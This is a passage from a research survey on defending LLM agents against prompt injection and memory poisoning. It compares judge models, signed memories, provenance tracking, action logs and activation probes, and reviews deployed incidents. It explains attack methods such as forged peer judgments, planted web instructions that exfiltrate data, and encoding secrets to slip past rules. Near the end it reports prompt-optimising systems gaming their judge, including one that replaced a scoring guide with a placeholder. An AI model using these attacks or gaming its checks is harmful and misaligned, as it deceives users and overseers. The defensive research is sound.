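Replacing a judge with a model that can't follow instructions doesn't solve the problem. The two classifiers in the table, PromptGuard and PIGuard, let through far more adaptive attacks than fixed ones. Datta and colleagues propose another check that doesn't generate text but compares sentences for contradictions. They report attack success near zero, but an attacker can still look for wording that such a model misclassifies.

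Geng and colleagues also tested false statements that contained no instruction. These misled the main model in 81% of cases without a defence, 78% with DataFilter, 82% with PromptArmor and 81% with PIGuard. The trade-off that weakened the rewritten instructions in the Kev test doesn't apply here, because a false fact doesn't need to sound like a command to work. An attacker who only wants the model to repeat a falsehood can therefore write in an ordinary tone without weakening the attack.

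### Forged statements from fellow judges

Some panels let judges read one another's opinions before voting, which gives an attacker another way to influence them. Shu (2026) tested this in *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* with seven judges from seven companies, who had to pick the better of two answers about an image. Before the final verdict, each judge saw a statement about the image, supposedly from another panel member.

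When the statement was a forgery containing a false claim, judges abandoned 35.4% of their correct verdicts on one set of images and 33.2% on another. When it was a genuine mistake by another judge, they abandoned 23.6% and 12.5%, though the 12.5% figure is based on only 38 cases. The forgeries were written to be short and confident, which may explain why they changed more verdicts. The most resistant judge changed 17.1% of its correct verdicts, and the least resistant changed 47.9%.

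With the wording held constant, attributing a statement to another judge instead of to the judge itself changed the share of overturned verdicts by 0.17 percentage points, which could be chance. The judges seem to have responded to the claim itself rather than to its supposed source.

Shu's repair uses blind votes, the answers judges gave about the image before seeing anyone else's opinion. If a quoted statement conflicts with the majority of the other judges' blind votes, the system discards it and keeps the verdict the judge reached without it. On the larger set of images, this blocked 84.9% of the forged statements that were false and discarded 4.9% of the genuine, correct ones. The forgeries lowered accuracy by 20.3 percentage points without the repair and by 0.50 points with it. The loss shrank by more than 84.9%, probably because the forgeries that got through often matched what most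 judges already believed, leaving fewer correct verdicts to overturn.

The repair assumes that most judges are right, so it fails when they share a blind spot, as Kohli found they often do. Judges may also gain little from reading one another's statements. With the repair in place, genuine statements raised accuracy by 1.91 points, which could be due to chance. An operator could avoid the problem with little loss of accuracy by collecting each judge's vote without showing it to the others.

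Shu's attacker must be able to change the field that carries the judges' opinions, for example by breaking into the software that passes messages between them. Writing a document for the panel to check isn't enough. Some memory checks are more exposed. A-MemGuard's judge reads a line of reasoning derived from every retrieved memory, including any planted ones, so an attacker can influence what the judge reads without breaking into anything.

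In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six small open models judge whether harmless and harmful items were safe, then judge them again after reading a message in which six invented peers either gave the wrong answer or abstained.

| False alarms on harmless items | Average judge | Majority of six |
|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
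| Six peers wrongly say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

The vote made the result in the last row worse because the message had swayed nearly all the judges in the same direction. Asking the judges again with peers who abstained was enough to double the panel's false-alarm rate.

The judges were much harder to push towards "safe" than towards "unsafe". When they disagreed with the peers, they switched from "safe" to "unsafe" in 75.3% of cases, but from "unsafe" to "safe" in only 16.8%. The panel's miss rate on harmful items rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. If judges of retrieved documents behave the same way, forged opinions would do little to help planted text pass a gate, but they could make the gate reject good documents, which would help an attacker who wants to suppress a page, such as a competitor's.

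These panels judged images and unsafe content, and nobody appears to have repeated the tests on corrupted documents or memories. The effect may also vary with the model. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), showing judges other agents' contributions raised some judges' ratings of an answer and lowered other judges' ratings of it.

### How to read results from fixed examples

Many defences besides DataFilter do worse against adaptive attacks than in fixed tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, found that most of 12 defences, including model-based filters, failed against attackers who adapted to them.

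A check's score against fixed examples is an upper estimate of its protection, because an attacker who can adapt can also reuse those examples and so should do at least as well, apart from sampling error. Only a test with a capable attacker can show how much better such an attacker would do. The same caution applies to memory checks, since MemShield's recall roughly halved once a simulated attacker disguised the metadata. The excellent scores of Gowda's judge and of Pulipaka and colleagues' best document scanner come from fixed examples, so they are also upper estimates.

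Adaptive tests are hard to compare because results depend on the attacker and the main model. Against PIGuard, attacks succeeded 79% of the time in Geng and colleagues' test. In *CounterSteer* (2026), they succeeded 16.6% of the time with one main model and 36.0% with another, compared with 67.3% and 73.0% without a defence. A low figure may reflect a strong check or a weak attacker. For example, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence that works outside the model. Attack success was 4.2% with a standard attack and 2.6% with an adaptive one. A check outside the model may well be harder to sway, but the adaptive attack was written by hand, and hand-written attacks had also failed against DataFilter.

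A defence can still be worth having if it works less well against attackers who adapt to it. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing untrusted text to the main model as an image, because models are less likely to follow instructions in images. In a test with documents, no fixed attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 with this defence. Adaptive attackers succeeded in 17.8% of cases against GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 100% without the defence, and in 10.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 98.2%.

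Fixed tests are more reliable for corruption that isn't meant to fool the judge. A stale policy or a wrong date in Wikipedia doesn't adapt to the judge, so recall measured on a representative sample should hold until the material or the model changes. The false alarm rate on ordinary clean text should also hold, unless an attacker can influence the judge through something else in its prompt, as with the invented peers.

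## Comparisons with checks of origin and of internal signals

Whoever plants a text also chooses its wording, so a check that reads the wording relies on evidence the attacker controls. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, conclude that a system should instead check a memory against a record the attacker can't write. Checking where a text came from, and mostly ignoring how it reads, is the strongest rival to using judges. Theory supports this approach, because a judge that sees only the text can't use origin to separate two notes with identical wording. MemShield's metadata tier, which takes this approach, caught 99% of planted batches without reading them. Such checks are also fast, and an attacker can't get past them by improving the wording.

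### Signed memories

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, has a server sign each memory when the agent saves it. The server holds a secret key K and computes a short code, or tag, from the memory's text, session and time:

tag = HMAC_K(text, session, time)

HMAC is a standard function whose output, called a tag, nobody can feasibly produce without the secret key. When a memory is retrieved, the server recomputes its tag and discards the memory if the new tag doesn't match the stored one.

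Sharma tested this on an assistant for an invented company, with ten true policies in its memory. In each of 15 scenarios, an attacker added a false policy, such as a wrong spending limit. Without a defence, unsigned false entries succeeded in 93 to 100% of scenarios. A filter for suspicious words and unusual content left the rate at 87 to 100%. Signatures reduced it to 0% because, by design, unsigned entries never reach the model. The rate will stay at 0% as long as the key stays secret and every legitimate write goes through the server.

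Signing entries protects against someone who writes directly to the database, for example through a misconfigured cloud store. But in the attack that Pulipaka and colleagues studied, the assistant saves the false memory itself, so the server would sign it like any other entry. When the false entries in Sharma's study carried valid signatures, attacks still succeeded 93 to 100% of the time if signing was the only defense.

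SMSR therefore adds a vote. It retrieves up to m signed memories, draws five of them at random and has the model answer from those five. It does this five times. A judge labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label. If one of the m memories is planted, each draw includes it with probability p = 5/m. Assume the worst, that the planted memory determines the answer whenever it is drawn. The chance that at least three of the five answers are malicious is then

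10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With 11 memories to draw from, p is 45% and the formula gives 41.5%. With 20, p is 25% and the formula gives 10.4%. Sharma measured each rate below in 450 trials.

| Signed false entries | Clean memories in the store | Worst case by the formula | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 10 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
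| 3 | 10 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

In the small store, attack success was 0% for unsigned entries and about 38% for a single signed entry, even after the vote. The vote is much more effective when the store has enough clean memories on the same subject, but a few more planted ones make it nearly useless. In a more realistic test with 20 clean memories, the attacker only talked to the assistant, which wrote the false memory itself. The vote reduced attack success in that test from 65.3% to 5.3%.

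The vote takes ten model calls per question instead of one. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%, but each setting had only about 20 questions, so the drop is a difference of one answer.

The vote also depends on a language model as judge. In a single run of the 15 scenarios, the attack succeeded in 14 when Sharma counted votes by exact wording and in two when he counted the judge's labels. Answers based on the false entry tended to use the same words, while the other answers varied in wording. Each test scenario specified both the right answer and the attacker's. In ordinary use nobody supplies these, so a judge could at best group the answers that make the same claim.

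Sharma also compared SMSR with a simplified A-MemGuard, which discards the answer based on memories if it differs from the model's answer without them. Attacks succeeded in 3.8% of trials, fewer than with SMSR. But a model can't correctly state an invented company's policies without its memories, so this version would presumably discard answers based on true policies too. Sharma gives no accuracy for it on ordinary questions.

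### Tracking what a memory came from

Ouyang and Hou built MemLineage for memories that an agent writes on the basis of other texts. It signs each memory and also records its parents, the texts the model had in front of it at the time. Each parent p of a new memory c gets a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced c. Trusted text has level 0 and text from outside has level 3. A new memory takes the highest level among its influential parents:

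level(c) = the largest level(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ

Suppose an assistant turns the office-productivity guide into a note about urgent emails and later summarises that note in a list of the user's habits. Both memories inherit the guide's level if each weight is above the threshold τ.

The agent may still recall such memories, but before it takes a sensitive action, such as sending money or running code, a program checks the level of the memories behind that action. The program can refuse the action, ask the user, or replace a suspect value with one from a trusted source, such as the account number on a verified bill. Ouyang and Hou tried 13 sensitive actions where the agent had both trusted and outside text. When every action with outside text in view was blocked, the agent completed none of them. Checking each value separately blocked all 13 of the attacker's values and still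 let the agent complete nine of the actions.

The main results for MemLineage come from scripted agents, so they show whether it works as designed rather than how often it would work in practice. MemLineage stopped all three attacks tested. Signatures alone stopped only the attack in which the writer had no registered key. They failed when a false entry arrived through an authorised route and when the agent wrote the harmful memory itself. In small tests with live models, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage, although the latter result is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

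MemLineage has to record every parent of a memory and weigh it correctly. In one version, a judge sets the weights by reading texts that may be planted. Suppose it gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 30% less than the one before. The weights are then 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22, so with the threshold τ at 0.3, the fifth memory in the chain loses the outside label. By default, MemLineage trusts a memory with no parent above the threshold, so the attack succeeds. The attack also succeeds if the agent fails to record the parent.

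A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on memories without a recorded parent, but this also blocks reminders that users entered themselves. An operator can avoid using the judge by giving every retrieved text a weight of 1, but a memory then counts as outside text even if the outside document was unrelated to it.

Even a perfect record of parents would protect only the actions on the operator's list. That list would probably not include ranking an inbox or recommending a brand, so the note about urgent emails could still cause harm.

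A label also works better when a program enforces it. Pulipaka and colleagues put tags around outside documents and told the assistant not to save memories from tagged text. The success rate of planting memories about how the assistant talks fell from 99.8% to 4.6% with GPT-5.5 and to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was still 69.6% with GPT-5.4 and 78.8% with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Checking a claim against a log of actions

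Some false memories concern the agent's own past, such as a note that it has already validated a source. An agent that believes the note skips the check. Proof-of-Execution Memory (PoEM), Rahman and Kim's defence, keeps a separate log that only the program carrying out the agent's actions can write to. Each time a safety step runs, the program adds an event with the action a, the subject x (such as the source), the step number s and the previous event's code. The new code is

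mᵢ = HMAC_k(aᵢ, xᵢ, sᵢ, mᵢ₋₁)

Because each code depends on the one before, nobody without the key k can add or change an event unnoticed. When the agent tries to skip a safety step, the program looks for a matching event in an intact log. If the program finds none, it performs the step.

Rahman and Kim tested an agent on three tasks: inserting a medical record, answering a question and completing a purchase. The table shows how often reworded false notes made the agent skip the safety step, and how many legitimate skips each defence still allowed. SENTINEL is a published filter that looks for suspicious phrases.

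| Defence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Legitimate skips kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 44% | 99–100% |
| SENTINEL | 99% | 99% | 43% | 66–67% |
| Filter for unusual notes | 85% | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Signatures | 99% | 99% | 44% | 98–100% |
| Always performing the step | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PoEM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |

Signatures did not stop the attack because the attacker worked through a compromised plug-in that had permission to write, so the false claims carried valid signatures. The filter for unusual notes failed because many false notes resembled the agent's real ones, but it compared only words, and a better detector might catch more. None of the defences in the table used a language model as a judge.

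The attack worked better on the two GPT models than on the small Llama model. Rahman and Kim attribute this to the stronger models' better reading comprehension, which let them understand the hint that the step was done. All three models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones.

PoEM's zero follows from its rule, much like SMSR's zero for unsigned entries. Rahman and Kim also attacked the rule directly, with a forged log event, a genuine event about a different source, and a note that the source was exempt from validation. PoEM blocked all three. Searching a log of 1,000 events took 1.5 milliseconds, while one call to the model took about 1.2 seconds.

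The log covers only decisions that the operator has connected to it, and an old event permits skipping a step indefinitely unless the operator sets an expiry date. The log records that a step ran, but not what it found. If an agent looked up a customer's plan and then saved the wrong one, the log would confirm the lookup, but the error would remain. A preference, such as wanting invoices by post, does not correspond to any action, so no event could confirm or refute it.

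### When harmful and ordinary use look the same

The pattern of actions in a log might also reveal an attack. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tested this for planted memories that tell an agent to send emails to an outside address. If the agent can learn the address only by looking it up in memory, it must do so before sending the email. This order held in all 289 successful attacks that met the condition, across several experiments on email and document sharing. A classifier given only the order and number of tool calls distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.99.

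Leong then measured false alarms on ordinary work, following a preregistered plan. Thirteen models ran 4,160 harmless sessions, in which the agent was to look up facts such as a deadline and email the team. The classifier flagged 24.7% of sessions when the lookup was optional and 57.6% when the instructions required it. It flagged every session in which a lookup came before an email and none of the others. A model's false alarm rate therefore depended on how often it looked something up before emailing. The rate was 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which emailed without looking anything up, and 76 to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models, which checked their memory first.

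If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of alerts would be correct, even at the lower false-alarm rate.

Checking the recipient did not prevent false alarms. In another set of harmless tasks that required writing to clients, suppliers or auditors, a rule against outside recipients flagged all 129 emails. A narrower rule that flagged outside emails only when they followed a lookup still flagged 58 of them (45%). An earlier version of the paper recommended the classifier as a first filter, but Leong has since withdrawn that advice.

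The classifier also misses attacks when the agent's software inserts memories into the prompt without a tool call, as many assistants do. In tests with GPT-4.1, it flagged all 39 successful attacks when the agent looked up the memory, but none of the 57 when the software inserted it. An operator who also logs these insertions could recover the lost information, but would then face the same false alarms.

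An agent that recalls a client's address and writes to the client performs the same sequence of operations as one that recalls an attacker's address and writes to the attacker. The two cases differ in the content of the memory and whether it fits the task, and a judge can examine both. Leong considers a check of content or intent the natural next candidate but did not test one.

### Reading the model's internal state

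While a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier trained to tell clean texts from poisoned ones by their activations. Pulipaka and colleagues averaged the activations over each document and trained probes for six models. The best single-layer probes had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99, and 125 training documents were enough to reach an AUROC above 0.95. The middle and later layers gave the clearest signal.

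A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of reading, because the model computes the activations anyway. But it belongs to one model. When Pulipaka and colleagues moved probes between models using a shared set of main directions in the activations, AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.54, which is guessing. They then aligned the models first. If X and Y hold two models' activations for the same texts, orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the rotation R that brings them closest together:

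minimise ‖XR − Y‖

With this step, the transferred probes reached 0.74 to 0.85 for nearly all pairs of models, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for probes trained directly on the receiving model.

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (November 2026), Alpman found that 600 ordinary, unlabeled sentences are enough for this alignment. Across 30 pairs drawn from six models, transferred probes kept 94 to 99.5% of their advantage over guessing on the main tasks, which concerned properties of the input text. For example, if a probe trained on the receiving model had an AUROC of 0.95, the transferred one would have at least 0.92. An operator who changes models may therefore not need a new set of poisoned examples.

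These AUROCs don't show how many false alarms a probe would raise in use, and false alarms were the main weakness of the jailbreak detectors that read activations. Pulipaka and colleagues' probes were trained on documents that push the assistant to save something, and it is unknown whether they would react to a false fact in ordinary prose. A probe also gives only a score, while the document scanners in the same study could locate the planted passage as well.

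Attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it processes the next, is a weaker signal. In every vulnerable model that Pulipaka and colleagues examined, planted text received more attention when the attack succeeded than when it failed. For Qwen-3.6-35B, the average was 0.0014 in successful attacks and 0.0008 in failed ones. But GPT-OSS-20B also gave the planted text noticeable attention and never saved the memory, so high attention may mean only that the model registered the text.

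Gradient-based Masked Token Probability (GMTP), which San Kim and colleagues published in 2025, uses internal signals from the search program instead of the main model. It finds the words that contribute most to a passage's match with the question, hides them, and uses a model trained to fill in blanks to estimate how likely those words were. Improbable words suggest that someone inserted them to push the passage up the ranking. Kim and colleagues report that GMTP removed over 90% of poisoned content. Like the wording test in *TriShieldRAG*, it should do worse on well-written falsehoods, which contain no improbable words.

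Checks that use probes or attention need access to the model's internal computations, which companies that sell models as an online service don't normally provide. GMTP needs the search program's gradients, which show how its score changes with each word, and a second model to fill in the blanks. A judge needs only the text and can come from a different company than the main model. A customer could run a small open model alongside the service and probe the small model's activations, but would then pay for a second model to read everything, as with a judge.

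### Finding the cause after harm

Once a planted memory has done damage, an investigator knows what went wrong, information that the earlier checks did not have. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this information for causal attribution, which looks for the memories that the harmful behaviour depended on. It combines this with a search for entries that are structurally unusual in the store.

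The simplest form of causal attribution is to repeat the task with one memory removed at a time. Suppose an assistant retrieved four memories, including a note about urgent emails, and then put a fraudulent email at the top of a list. If the email drops down the list only when the note is removed, the note was a cause. This takes four repetitions, or more if the model's answers vary from run to run.

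Removing notes one at a time fails when two planted notes give the same advice, because the remaining note still has the same effect. The investigator then has to remove pairs, and there are six pairs among four notes and 190 among 20. A record of how notes were derived, like MemLineage's, would shorten the search because the investigator could remove all notes derived from the same document together.

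A memory can contribute to a harmful action without being corrupt. If an assistant sends a confidential file to the wrong person, it may have relied on both a planted instruction and a correct note of where the file is stored. Somebody still has to decide which of the two is wrong, and a language model judge given the memories, the task and the outcome is well placed to suggest an answer.

Rahman and Kim count *MemAudit* among the defences that look for unusual entries, but their filter for unusual notes ran before any harm was known. The filter's 85% failure rate on the GPT models therefore doesn't measure how well an audit done after harm is discovered would find the entry that caused it.

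### What a judge adds

| Check | Sees | Misses | Costs | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | What the text claims or asks for, and how it fits the task | False private facts in ordinary wording; text written to sway it | At least one model call per item or batch | The text, and ideally its context |
| Signatures | Who saved the memory | Anything saved by an authorised writer | Almost nothing | A secret key and control of every write |
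| SMSR's vote | Whether an answer survives without some of the memories | Several planted memories on one subject | Ten model calls per question | Many clean memories on the subject |
| MemLineage | Which texts a memory came from | Unrecorded links; harm through unlisted actions | Under 1 ms, or a model call per write if a judge sets the weights | A complete record and a list of sensitive actions |
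| PoEM | Whether a safety step ran | Wrong results; decisions not connected to the log | About 1.5 ms per 1,000 events | Trusted code that writes the log |
| Order of tool calls | Whether a lookup came before an email | Memories inserted without a tool call | 25 to 58% false alarms in ordinary work | A log of tool calls |
| Activation probes | The model's reaction to the text | Probably attacks unlike the training examples | Almost nothing if the main model is open | Internal access and labelled examples |
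| GMTP | Improbable words that help a passage rank | Well-written falsehoods | Extra computation per passage | The search program's gradients and a second model |
| Causal attribution | Which memories the harm depended on | Harm nobody noticed; notes that duplicate each other | Many repetitions of the task | Saved memories and a repeatable task |

A judge is the only check in the table that can compare a claim with general knowledge or with another document. It can therefore help catch corruption that has valid signatures and derives from trusted sources, such as an outdated policy in the company's own files, a contradiction between two honest authors or a mistake in the agent's own notes. A judge can also tell useful outside text from harmful outside text, which matters because most of what an assistant retrieves comes from outside.

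Knowing where notes came from can in turn make a judge's flags far more reliable. In the earlier example of 10,000 notes, ten of them corrupted, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate flagged about 100 good notes. Suppose all ten corrupted notes and 5% of the clean ones derive from outside documents. If the system sends the judge only notes with an outside source, the judge reads about 510 notes and raises about five false alarms, and it still catches as many corrupted notes. This assumes that the record of sources is complete and that the judge errs no more often on outside material than on other notes. The agent's own mistakes would still need a separate check.

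## Observations of deployed systems

The evidence from systems in use consists mainly of a Microsoft survey of links, two demonstrations by security researchers, a small test on live products and vendors' advice to customers. Little of it measures how often a judge is right. One engineer's account describes in detail the mistakes judges made in production, but those judges didn't check documents or memories.

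### Real attempts and demonstrations

In February 2026, Microsoft reported 50 real-world attempts to plant favourable memories in AI assistants. The companies behind them work in fields such as finance, health and legal services, and one is a security vendor. The attempts often used a link behind a button that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it sent the user's assistant a ready-made request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

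Such a request reaches the assistant as the user's own message, so an assistant that saves only what the user asks for could still save it, and a provenance record might list the user as the author. A judge that read the message could detect that summarising an article doesn't require a lasting preference for its publisher. But some users do want their assistant to remember a source, and the judge would have to allow those requests.

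Microsoft advises security teams to search emails, chat messages and click records for links to assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember", "trusted", "future" or "cite". This keyword rule involves no model, and it would also flag a harmless link that asks for a summary of an article on the future of solar power. Microsoft does not give the rule's recall or false-alarm rate. Every attempt in the report contained a phrase such as "remember" or "in future conversations", but if Microsoft found them by searching for similar keywords, it would almost certainly have missed attempts without those keywords.

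In 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack on a travel assistant it had built on Amazon's Bedrock service. The assistant opened a web page containing planted instructions. Bedrock has a language model summarise each session for later use and can keep the summaries for up to a year. The model copied the instructions into its summary. Days later, the assistant booked a trip as requested and also sent the booking details to an outside server.

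Unit 42 ran the demonstration with Amazon's guardrails off. Amazon replied that turning them on gives effective protection. Unit 42 agrees that the built-in safeguards can stop this attack but reports no test with them on. One safeguard is a model judge that decides whether the user's input is safe to process. In the demonstration, the user supplied only a link to a page containing the planted text, so a judge that saw only the user's input would have had little evidence of the attack.

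The other demonstration concerned a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Cisco found the flaw and named it MemoryTrap, and one of its researchers described it in an OWASP article in May 2026. Planted text from one software project could reach the assistant's memory and influence its work on other projects, even after a restart. From version 2.1.50, Claude Code no longer places users' memories in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model treats as especially authoritative. Anthropic's fix closed the path Cisco had found, but it doesn't involve a judge or help anyone recognise a false memory.

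### Tests on live products

Pulipaka and colleagues tried some of their attacks by hand on the public websites of four assistants. The table shows how many of the planted memories each assistant saved. The tested versions date from spring 2026, so the counts may not apply to later ones.

| Product | Talk | Actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking | 12 of 13 | 12 of 12 | 24 of 25 |
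| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 19 | 6 of 6 | 24 of 25 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 12 | 22 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 10 of 13 | 6 of 12 | 16 of 25 |

The team wanted to test whether its laboratory set-up resembled the real products, so it used only attacks that had already worked on the same model in the laboratory. Claude's result of 24 out of 25 (96%) therefore applies only to those attacks, not to planted memories in general. If attacks that fail in the laboratory also fail on the website, Claude's live rates would be about 61% for talk (its laboratory rate of 64.2% × 18/19) and 6.5% for actions. The same calculation gives about 92% and 97% for ChatGPT.

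These tests also provide some indirect evidence about the companies' own checks. If ChatGPT and Claude screened memory writes at all, the screening stopped at most one of the 25 attacks on each. With so few cases, the true success rate for such attacks could be anywhere from 80% to almost 100%. Gemini's lower count may not be due to screening, since it sometimes replied that it couldn't form memories although the feature was on, or reported saving a memory that never appeared in the list. The team didn't test whether the live products later acted on what they had saved.

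Another laboratory test by Pulipaka and colleagues suggests that the software around a model matters as much as the model. They ran three models in imitations of the GPT, Claude and Gemini products. Each imitation had its own standing instructions, memory tool and way of presenting documents. The table shows how many of 100 planted memories each model saved.

| Model | GPT-style set-up | Claude-style set-up | Gemini-style set-up |
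|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 36 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 46 | 80 |

In the team's reconstructions, Claude's standing instructions warn the model about malicious memories, while ChatGPT's only discourage saving trivial or sensitive details. The warning may explain part of the difference, but the set-ups also differed in many other ways, and the wording of the attack may have suited the GPT-style one best. In all three set-ups, the assistant decided what to save, without a separate judge.

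### Checks that follow rules

OWASP (2025) released a list of the ten main security risks for AI agents in December, with input from more than 100 contributors. The sixth, ASI06 (Memory and Context Poisoning), covers agents that carry untrusted input into later work. OWASP argues that memory deserves the same scrutiny as passwords and other sensitive controls. *OWASP ASI06*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, recommends checking what an agent writes to memory, separating different users' memories, scoring provenance, letting unverified entries expire and having people review risky cases. Normally, only checking memory writes would require a judge, and simple rules can do part of that checking.

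Agent Memory Guard, OWASP's own example of a defence, is a free program that sits between an agent and its memory and uses rules to check everything the agent reads or writes. It checks for phrases typical of planted instructions, passwords and personal data, changes to protected entries, and entries of unusual size. For entries that should never change, it stores a hash, a short code computed from the text, and compares it with a newly computed hash at each check. The operator chooses whether the program allows, edits, quarantines or blocks an entry that matches a rule, and can restore the memory to an earlier state.

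Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports that the program caught 37 of 40 attacks (92.5%) and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless samples. A typical check took 59 microseconds, about 20,000 times faster than the language-model judge in Gowda's tests. With so few harmless samples, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 22%. The reported rates imply that 17 of the 40 attacks involved leaked secrets or oversized entries. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the program catches false memories in ordinary wording, which contain nothing for its rules to match.

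The three misses fell just outside the rules' exact limits. Two were access keys slightly longer than the pattern allowed, one with 37 characters instead of the expected 36, and the third was an entry just under the size limit. Attackers can read the rules, which are public, and the project's leader, Vaishnavi Gudur, told Help Net Security that encoding or splitting a secret can get it past the pattern. The project plans to add machine learning in a future version and to run tests with attackers who know the rules.

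American Express built Context Inspector, a research prototype, to catch problems that nobody planted. It checks the passages retrieved for a question just before the main model reads them. American Express describes six scores, all of which a program calculates without a model judge:

- Coverage: the share of the required points that the passages address.
- Token use: the share of the available space that they fill.
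- Source starvation: the share of required sources that are missing.
- Contradiction density: the share of pairs of passages that conflict.
- Freshness: how recent the passages are, with more weight on relevant ones.
- Admissibility: the share that the user and the task are allowed to use.

The system calls the main model only if every score is within its limit. For example, four passages form six pairs, so one conflicting pair gives a contradiction density of 1/6. The sample settings allow no conflicting pairs, so this set of passages fails.

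The program finds conflicts by comparing labelled fields, such as a version number. It can't detect contradictions between passages of prose unless somebody has first turned their claims into fields. A language model could do this conversion, but its mistakes would affect the score.

Freshness is also a crude substitute for reading. With the sample settings, a passage that is *a* days old scores

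e^(−0.01*a*)

and the average has to be at least 0.70. A set of passages that are all 36 or more days old therefore fails, even if every one is still correct. A year-old policy that still applies scores 0.03, while a planted passage added yesterday scores 0.99. American Express also describes a version that uses explicit start and end dates, which avoids this problem if authors record the dates. All the examples in the article are synthetic, and it gives no error rates.

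### Checks that use a second model

In *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends checking an agent's statements before the agent stores them in memory. Otherwise, other agents may take for facts hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. A first check scores how well a statement agrees with a reference text. For important or complex cases, a second model acts as a judge. It receives the original material, the agent's output and evaluation instructions, and returns an assessment with a level of confidence. AWS warns that keyword matching isn't enough and that the model that wrote a statement shouldn't rate its certainty.

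A model that checks summaries against their source can catch a summary that adds something the source never contained. It is much less suited to catching false text planted in the source itself. If a document contains a false new account number for a supplier, a note that accurately records the number matches the document, so the comparison gives no grounds for rejecting it.

Amazon's AgentCore Memory uses a language model to compare new information with similar stored memories and decide whether to add it, update an existing entry or skip it. This keeps the memory tidy but doesn't establish which version is true, so the model could replace a correct memory with a newer false one. The product marks the old entry as invalid instead of deleting it, so an investigator may be able to restore it.

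AWS also recommends that when a check finds a false statement, the system should flag everything the same agent stored in that session, check it all again before other agents use it, and warn any agents that may already have read it. This helps because one bad memory often leads to others. It also makes false alarms waste more work, since a single wrong flag triggers a recheck of the whole session. AWS publishes no error rates for any of these checks.

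Microsoft lists several protections for its Copilot assistant and AI services: filters for known attack patterns, separation of users' instructions from outside content, controls that let users see and delete memories, and continuous monitoring. Microsoft doesn't specify in the list whether a language model does any of the filtering, and it doesn't include error rates.

### Judges that failed in production

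*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) describes several months of running systems that improve their own prompts. One model proposes a change to a prompt, another judges the proposal, and the system runs a set of tests to see whether the change helped. The tasks were mostly reviewing contracts and company policies, with one set of tests on software quality. The judges graded answers and prompt changes, so their error rates don't carry over to checking memories or retrieved text, but some of the same failures could happen to a gate.

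In one case, the model that proposed changes to a judge's prompt replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies then no longer contained scores, and the software recorded each missing score as 3 out of 5 without reporting a problem. Since most of the reference scores were near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt. A gate that filters passages using a judge's verdicts also needs a default for verdicts it can't read. Ghadamyari and Habibi's gate let unscored passages through, so a fault that disabled the judge would have let through every passage, including those the gate was meant to stop.

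In another case, a program had wrongly recorded some contract clauses as compliant. An agent correctly reported that a contract lacked required tax clauses, but the judge relied on the faulty record and marked the answer wrong. The system then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt so that the agent would agree with the judge. A memory judge with a corrupted reference could do similar damage by rejecting correct notes that conflict with it.

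Judges also rewarded style. One system learned to fill its explanations with terms that the judge tended to approve, which raised the share of approved explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the agent any better at finding problems. Another judge gave 4 out of 5 to a software library that had passwords written into its code and discarded every error message. The judge credited the library for this error handling, which it called defensive.

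Wahi gives higher authority to fixed rules and to test results. A rule can reject a change that the judge has approved, but the judge can't approve a change that a rule has rejected. In about 50 rounds of improvement, Wahi counts 13 cases in which these safeguards rejected or reversed a change:

| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| Test results got worse after the change | 6 |
| The change told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
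| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder had replaced the scoring guide | 1 |
| An agent passed a test that no honest agent could pass | 1 |

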